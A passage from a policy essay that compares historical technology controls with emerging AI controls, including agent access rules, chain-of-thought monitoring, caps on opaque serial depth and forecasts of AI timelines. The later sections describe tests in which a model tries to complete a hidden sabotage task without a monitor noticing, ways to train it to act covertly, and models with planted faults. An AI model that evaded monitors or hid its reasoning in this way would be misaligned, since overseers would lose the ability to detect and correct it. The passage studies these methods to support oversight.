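Compulsory access checks in 2024 might also have sent developers to a simpler rival with no checks. Yet the mistakes were in the details of the rules. Requiring servers to be able to identify who authorised a request would not have prescribed a method, though somebody would still have had to decide what counted as proof.

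Nguyen argues for urgency because he expects purchasing decisions in the next three years to create dependencies that last a generation. He also argues that untrustworthy products eventually stop spreading, and cites companies that banned OpenClaw. MCP is a counterexample so far, because it grew enormously while authorization was optional.

### Can the standards still change?

MCP's most disruptive change came when it was already in very wide use. Before July 2026, a client opened a session with a server and had to send later requests to the machine that held it. The new version removed sessions, so each request carries everything the server needs. Developers had ten weeks to test the change, and the official toolkits in four programming languages supported it on release day. Many developers could adopt most of the change by updating a toolkit, but those who relied on sessions had to rewrite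 part of their software.

When the maintainers announced the release, they said they didn't intend breaking changes to be the norm (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Features now stay for at least twelve months after they deprecate them. At a meeting that March, large companies had complained that supporting old versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt", according to a Model Context Protocol proposal. The proposal also quotes the project's principle that removing anything from the specification is "nearly impossible".

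The Model Context Protocol could still add agent identity, but the work is at an early stage. The protocol's roadmap of 16 November 2026 describes the group responsible for agent identity as still forming. It also moves the next release from December to 30 March 2027, and proposals must be final two and a half months before that. Any proposal that misses the deadline must wait until September 2027, unless the maintainers publish it as an optional extension, which they can do at any time.

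Adding an optional identity check is therefore still easy, but making one compulsory gets harder with every server that relies on a pasted key or has no check at all. The companies behind the most popular AI applications could speed up adoption by warning users about such servers or refusing to connect to them, much as browser makers did with unencrypted websites. But every server they refuse makes their product less useful, so each company has a reason to wait for the others.

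## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The first access rules for AI agents came four months after the standard they applied to, and the American design criteria for reactors came after utilities had ordered about a hundred plants. Developers were free to ignore the access rules, but nobody could build a reactor without satisfying the regulator. The table compares these two cases with the other seven.

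| Control | When it arrived | Result or design? | Enforcement | Could rivals avoid it? | Did it change which design won? | Time to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-splicing rules | 1976, before any product | Both: a survival limit for one bacterium | Loss of federal grants | Yes, private firms could | Probably not | 2½ years to the first revision, 5 to the main exemption |
| Car exhaust limits | 1970, late for cars but early for converters | Result | No sale of cars that failed | No | Probably | About 2 years for the limits, but carmakers still use converters |
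| Reactor criteria | 1971, after utilities had chosen | Design | Licensing | Not in the United States | No, but they probably protected the winner | 55 years |
| Secure-computer ratings | 1983, before networked PCs spread | Mostly design at the higher levels | Government purchasing | Yes | No | 13 years to the first international replacement |
| OSI mandate for networks | 1990, with the market still open | Design | Government purchasing, with waivers | Yes | No | 5 years |
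| Monitoring of AI reasoning | 2024–25, before any leading company was known to use looped models | Assumes written reasoning | Company policy | Yes | It may have limited looping | Companies can change their policies at any time |
| EU AI Act | 2024, after ChatGPT | Results, plus a count of training operations | Fines and withdrawal from the market | Partly, by staying under the threshold | No sign so far | 8 months to postpone some duties; threshold unchanged |
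| Chip location checks | 2025–26, before any law required them | Result, in the US bill | Nvidia's terms for some customers | Yes | Too early to tell | Quick for software, years for circuits |
| Agent access rules | 2025, four months after the standard | A sign-in method | None | Yes | No sign so far | 3 to 8 months between versions |

### Timing matters only with enforcement

Arriving early was not enough for the secure-computer ratings and the OSI mandate to shape their markets. Both came while buyers still had a choice, but a company could ignore them and still sell to almost everyone. The exhaust limits are the only early control in the table that no competitor could avoid, and the only one that probably determined which option won. The reactor criteria were just as hard to avoid but came after the choice had been made.

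A control seems to need both good timing and real enforcement. Some smaller episodes fit this pattern too. ARPA forced its own network to switch to TCP/IP in 1983, and TCP/IP later prevailed over rival protocols. The Clipper chip came early, but buyers could refuse it. The wiretapping law CALEA was compulsory but came late, and it had no visible effect on which telephone switches dominated. The 1970 air-bag order had legal force but lacked a credible deadline.

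Web encryption is an apparent counterexample because it spread twenty years late and without a legal mandate. But it was an addition to the web, so nobody had to give up a rival design to adopt it. It seems that a late control can still get people to add a protection, though getting them to change the architecture is harder.

### Results-based rules can still favour a design

The exhaust law didn't name a technology, but its deadline and nitrogen oxide limit favoured the catalytic converter. Part 53, the new American reactor rules, doesn't prescribe a reactor type, but applicants can draw on far more of the data they need for light water designs. The secure computer design standards and the OSI networking standards locked in almost nobody because few customers wanted products built to them.

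The wording of a rule is a poor guide to whether it will entrench a design, because its deadline, test method and data requirements can matter more. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems had a different problem. They required results before standards bodies had finished the tests, and legislators had to postpone the duties.

Performance standards seem easier to correct. The EPA and Congress could change a grams-per-mile limit and leave the rest of the law alone, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took 20 years to write rules that weren't specific to light-water reactors. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, since reactor licensing covers much more than the three numbers in the exhaust limits.

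### Winners usually come first

In most of the cases, people built the control around a design that was already ahead of the alternatives. NIH's rules relied on the bacterium scientists already used, and the reactor criteria described plants that utilities had ordered. Monitors read chains of thought because models already wrote them. The EU chose training computation as its measure in 2023, when increasing it was the main way developers improved models, and NIST's plans for agent identity include protocols that companies had already adopted. This is hard to avoid because officials can examine a design only once it exists.

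The control can then help the leading design stay ahead, because rivals need exemptions and officials get most of their practice on the leading design. This effect was strong for light water reactors and brief for the laboratory bacterium.

When officials tried to set a standard before buyers had settled on one, as with OSI and the highest security ratings, buyers chose something else. Even the exhaust limits are only a partial exception, because Congress forced carmakers to use an idea they already had.

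An early control can therefore influence architecture only during a fairly narrow period, when at least one design is developed enough for officials to test and a rival is still viable. AI reasoning may be in that period now, since the best models still do most of their hard reasoning in text and looped models already work.

### What nine cases can't settle

Controls can be sorted into four combinations by whether they were early and whether competitors could avoid them. Only the exhaust limits were clearly both early and unavoidable. However, General Motors also wanted catalytic converters because they allowed better fuel economy. If it would have adopted them without the law, the exhaust limits no longer serve as the table's best example of a control that determined the winner.

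Enforcement also varied with the kind of product. The two historical controls that nobody in the market could avoid applied to cars and reactors, which are large physical objects made by a few big manufacturers. The two that sellers could most easily ignore applied to computer systems and networks. It is therefore impossible to tell from these cases how much of the effect came from strict enforcement and how much from regulating something that inspectors can find.

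Famous cases are over-represented as well. Historians mostly study technologies that spread, so a technology that an early rule stopped is unlikely to be included. That could lead people to underestimate both how powerful early controls are and how much damage they can do. The sample probably also misses controls that worked without attracting attention.

The cases also lack a comparison, since nobody observed what would have happened if, for example, Congress had set a looser nitrogen oxide limit in 1970 or OpenAI hadn't cared whether people could read its models' reasoning. The four AI cases are unfinished too, so an answer of "no sign so far" may become "yes" within a year.

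### Two earlier comparisons

A 2024 comparison by Vermeer, published by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on the type of technology. It examines whether nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering were dangerous, had military as well as civilian uses, had high barriers to entry, and depended on physical things that governments could control. The answers suggest different models for different kinds of AI. If AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on controllable hardware, something like the international system for nuclear weapons may suit it. If the risks are small, private bodies could lead, as they do for the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, the early rules for gene splicing may be a better model than the failed attempt to contain encryption.

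Vermeer also stresses agreement on norms. The gene-splicing pause held partly because a small group of researchers was discussing a narrow question of safety. Agreement on editing human embryos was weaker, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies despite national rules and earlier warnings. The exhaust limits complicate this conclusion, because they eventually worked even though Congress imposed them on an industry that objected.

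In Issues in Science and Technology, Aidinoff and Kaiser compared gene splicing with nuclear secrecy and the polygraph. They concluded that scientists' self-policing is never enough, that oversight has to include people outside the research community, and that reviews must recur. Vermeer draws a somewhat different lesson from gene splicing, emphasising consensus among the scientists, while Aidinoff and Kaiser emphasise the negotiations with everyone else. NIH's experience partly supports both, since expert agreement made it possible to loosen the rules quickly, but the scientists' rules didn't bind private companies.

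Neither comparison was designed to find out whether early controls change which design wins. But the polygraph is a useful extra test of enforcement. John Larson first used the machine on a real crime in 1921. The following year a judge rejected a polygraph result at a murder trial, and the case led to a federal rule excluding scientific evidence unless experts generally accepted the method. The rule was early and strict, but it applied only in court. By 1983, employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million polygraph tests a year to screen workers, according to an estimate that Aidinoff and Kaiser cite.

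### Acting too early against acting too late

In these cases, early control mostly did not leave people stuck with a bad rule, which is the usual objection to it. NIH's strictest requirements and the OSI mandate each lasted about five years, and legislators corrected the EU's draft before it bound anyone.

Nuclear secrecy is the most serious example on the other side. In 1946 Congress made categories of nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, and gave the government a monopoly on the material for reactors and bombs. This effectively kept private companies out of nuclear power until Congress loosened the law in 1954. Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that the system also blocked legitimate research and was used against critics. The secrecy didn't stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. An earlier attempt at secrecy backfired, because Soviet physicists noticed that American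 journals were publishing fewer papers on fission and concluded that the weapon was feasible.

Delay also causes many problems. Signed records took 13 years to cover half of internet routes, and developers of unusual reactors waited 55 years for rules that fitted their designs.

In most of the nine cases, acting too late did more lasting harm than acting too early. But the bad early rules did little damage largely because they were weak and applied only to grant recipients or government buyers, so the cases support strong early controls less than they seem to. A rule strong enough to change the architecture of AI models could also entrench a mistake, which makes nuclear secrecy a closer precedent for such a rule than OSI.

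The kind of harm also affects when to act. Judge Leventhal could favour giving carmakers another year because the extra pollution would be modest. If the harm were permanent, the same reasoning would favour acting early, even if some of the rules turned out to be unnecessary.

### What makes a control easier to revise

The cases contain several arrangements that helped people correct a rule, or could have. Each has a price.

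| Arrangement | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | NIH promised to review its rules at least once a year | Builders can't rely on today's rule lasting |
| Expiry date | The 1970 exhaust law allowed a suspension of one year only | The same argument returns when the time runs out |
| Optional parallel route | The NRC kept its older licensing routes beside Part 53 | Officials maintain several sets of rules, and users may stay on the weakest |
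| Results-based test | Grams of pollutant per mile | Somebody must develop the test and collect the data |

An end condition can replace the expiry date. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends that companies, other things being equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". Such a condition fits the reason for the rule better than a date would. But somebody has to decide when it has been met, and the companies that want the new architecture will have an incentive to say that it has.

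Uncertainty about whether a rule will change can put the companies that prepare best at a disadvantage, as it threatened to do to General Motors in 1973. A company that expects a change may reasonably hold off on investing, which makes it more likely that the rule will have to change.

The other danger is that lobbyists can press officials to weaken a rule that is easy to revise. The Federal Communications Commission, for example, withdrew its ruling on telephone security within ten months. Requiring an act of Congress for any change offers only some protection, since Congress repeatedly delayed the exhaust limits.

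One sensible compromise is to make the goal hard to change and the test easier to change. For instance, legislators would decide how much undetected misbehaviour is acceptable, and a technical body would update how evaluators measure it. A lenient test could still weaken a strict goal. The EPA's decision to let carmakers replace the converter during the durability test had some of this effect. Advance notice and a public vote, which NIH used for its own revisions, are a partial safeguard.

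### Is a cap on hidden depth a design standard?

A cap on opaque serial depth, the number of computing steps a model can take in a row without writing anything readable, is the main candidate for a measurable rule on AI architecture. Whether the cap would be a design standard depends on how people calculate the depth.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) breaks a network's computation into operations on at most two numbers. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of these operations between one readable point and the next. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step, so adding four numbers has a depth of two, because a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding 4,096 numbers has a depth of only 12.

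The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies (depth 1) and applies a simple function (1), for a depth of 2. The second multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4. The output layer multiplies (1) and adds (2), for a depth of 3. The total depth is 9.

For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

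depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, and both logarithms round up. For a hypothetical model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 13 and 17, so the depth is 64 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,504. Doubling the length of the text adds only 64 to the depth. Running all the layers twice doubles it to 11,008. If the model instead passed its internal state directly from each token to the next for 500 tokens, the depth would be about 2.75 million.

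These gaps make a cap on depth look attractive. According to Redwood Research, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. A cap of, for example, 20,000 would allow all of them and some looping, but still exclude models that reason at length in their internal numbers.

But the result depends on which points count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, produces a block of text by refining rough versions of it over many passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the comparable ordinary model if people can't understand what it carries from one pass to the next, and 1.1 times if they can. A regulator with a cap on depth would first have to decide whether to count those points as readable, and that decision could determine whether the model was legal.

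Redwood Research makes the decision more predictable by basing it on how developers build the model. Roughly, a point counts as readable if the model learned what to produce there from human material, and developers haven't added new kinds of output or retrained the model to treat its text as a code for something else. Evaluators can apply this test before training starts, but a model whose reasoning later drifts into gibberish keeps its low score.

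A cap would therefore apply to how developers build a model, and a shallow model would pass even if nobody could understand it. That makes the cap a design standard in practice, even though it is a number and permits many designs. Like the EU's compute threshold, it uses something measurable in advance as a proxy for what regulators care about. Redwood Research asks companies only to track and report depth. It also acknowledges a flaw in its measure, which gives the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high score because of long chains of very small calculations.

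### What a results-based test would measure

A results-based rule would test whether overseers can catch a model that is trying to deceive them. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion, opens with such a proposal. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in internal numbers. Evaluators would give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete without a monitor noticing. A company could use the model internally only if the model failed to complete difficult side tasks undetected. The monitor could use any tool the company actually uses, including ones that read the model's internal numbers, so the rule wouldn't favour written reasoning.

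Suppose a model attempts sabotage 200 times and succeeds 60 times, and the monitor catches 57 of those successes. Then 3 of the 200 attempts, or 1.5%, succeed undetected. The test would also need a limit on false alarms.

The score depends heavily on how hard the evaluators make the model try. Redwood Research suggests starting with a simple instruction to avoid the monitor, then improving the instruction, then training the model to do the task covertly. It also proposes that evaluators examine real misbehaviour from everyday use and look for the largest reasoning steps the model didn't write down. In a more demanding exercise, auditors would try to explain the behaviour of a model in which researchers had planted a hidden fault.

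One participant in the discussion prefers a rule about architecture, partly because a results-based test comes too late. By the time evaluators can test a model, the company has already paid to train it and wants to use it. Any doubt about the testing method becomes an argument for release, and returning to an older architecture would mean training again. The tests also cover only misbehaviour that people have thought of, whereas reading a chain of thought can reveal problems nobody expected.

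The same participant worries that a new architecture might do little harm at first but make silent reasoning improve faster with each generation. Evaluators might need several generations to notice, and by then the company might depend on the design. The test itself is therefore subject to Collingridge's dilemma. The reply in the discussion is that companies will drop an architecture more readily on evidence than on suspicion alone.

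Both sides have a point, and their approaches could be combined. Depth could serve as an early warning, triggering closer examination as training computation does in the EU, and the results of the sabotage tests could then decide what happens next. Redwood Research proposes something close to this, with outside reviews about every six months and possibly an extra one whenever a new method significantly increases the depth of a leading model. But companies could still ignore such a scheme, and the secure-computer ratings show that even a well-designed scheme achieves little when they can.

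### Building time and AI forecasts

The time it took to build each control depends on where one starts counting. In this table, it runs from a first formal step to when the control first had some effect.

| Control | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent access rules | First specification, November 2024 | First optional rules, March 2025 | 4 months |
| Tests of readable reasoning | Researchers' warning, July 2025 | OpenAI's measurements, December 2025 | 5 months |
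| California's SB 53 | Veto of an earlier bill, September 2024 | Law in force, January 2026 | 15 months |
| Chip location checks | Senate bill, May 2025 | No law by December 2026 | 19 months so far |
| Gene-splicing rules | Scientists' letter, July 1974 | NIH rules, June 1976 | 2 years |
| Secure-computer ratings | New government centre, 1981 | Published criteria, 1983 | 2 years |
| Car exhaust limits | Law, December 1970 | Converters on 1975 models | About 4 years |
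| EU duties for general-purpose models | First draft of the Act, April 2021 | Enforcement, August 2026 | 5 years |
| Reactor criteria | First draft, 1965 | Final version, 1971 | 6 years |
| OSI mandate | British proposal, 1977 | Requirement in force, 1990 | 13 years |
| Part 53 for reactors | First exploration, 2006 | Rules in force, 2026 | 20 years |

The controls that took two years or less were voluntary, applied only to grant recipients or government purchases, or, in California's case, mostly required companies to publish and report information. Those that required private companies to change a product or satisfy a regulator about its design took at least four years.

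Many forecasters now expect AI to change faster than that. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November forecast, predicts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecast also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

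Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone. They extrapolate it in several ways and get dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

The estimate is uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true overall figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible errors. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance. They had already moved their dates once this year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward the date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from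 late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts that move this much could move back, but most errors in the past 18 months have underestimated progress. Todd (2026) found this in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, after scoring predictions by experts, superforecasters and the public.

Others expect a longer wait. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that many people remain sceptical of the short forecasts.

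If the AI Futures Project is right that the capabilities will arrive by the end of 2027, less than 13 months remain. That is long enough for companies to start reporting opaque serial depth, for Nvidia to extend its location software, and for MCP's maintainers to add an agent identity standard. A chip feature that engineers haven't started designing would come too late, as would almost any new law that requires a different product. A date of 2030 would leave time for something like the exhaust limits and probably for a new generation of chips. If the sceptics are right and the date is closer to 2040, even a control as slow as the OSI mandate could be ready, though one as slow as Part 53 could not.

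Controls that can be built quickly are worth starting under any of these forecasts. Those that take longer to build will help only if advanced AI also takes longer to arrive, but that is no reason to postpone them, since starting later makes them more likely to be finished too late.

AI may also help people build oversight faster by writing monitoring software or finding flaws in a draft standard. Such help would probably have saved less time than one might hope in the historical cases, because disagreement slowed OSI's committees and weak incentives slowed the signing of internet routes.

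Faster progress also makes rules outdated sooner. Within nine months, the first reasoning model had created a gap in the EU's compute threshold. If progress is now twice as fast, a review every six months covers as much change as a yearly review used to.
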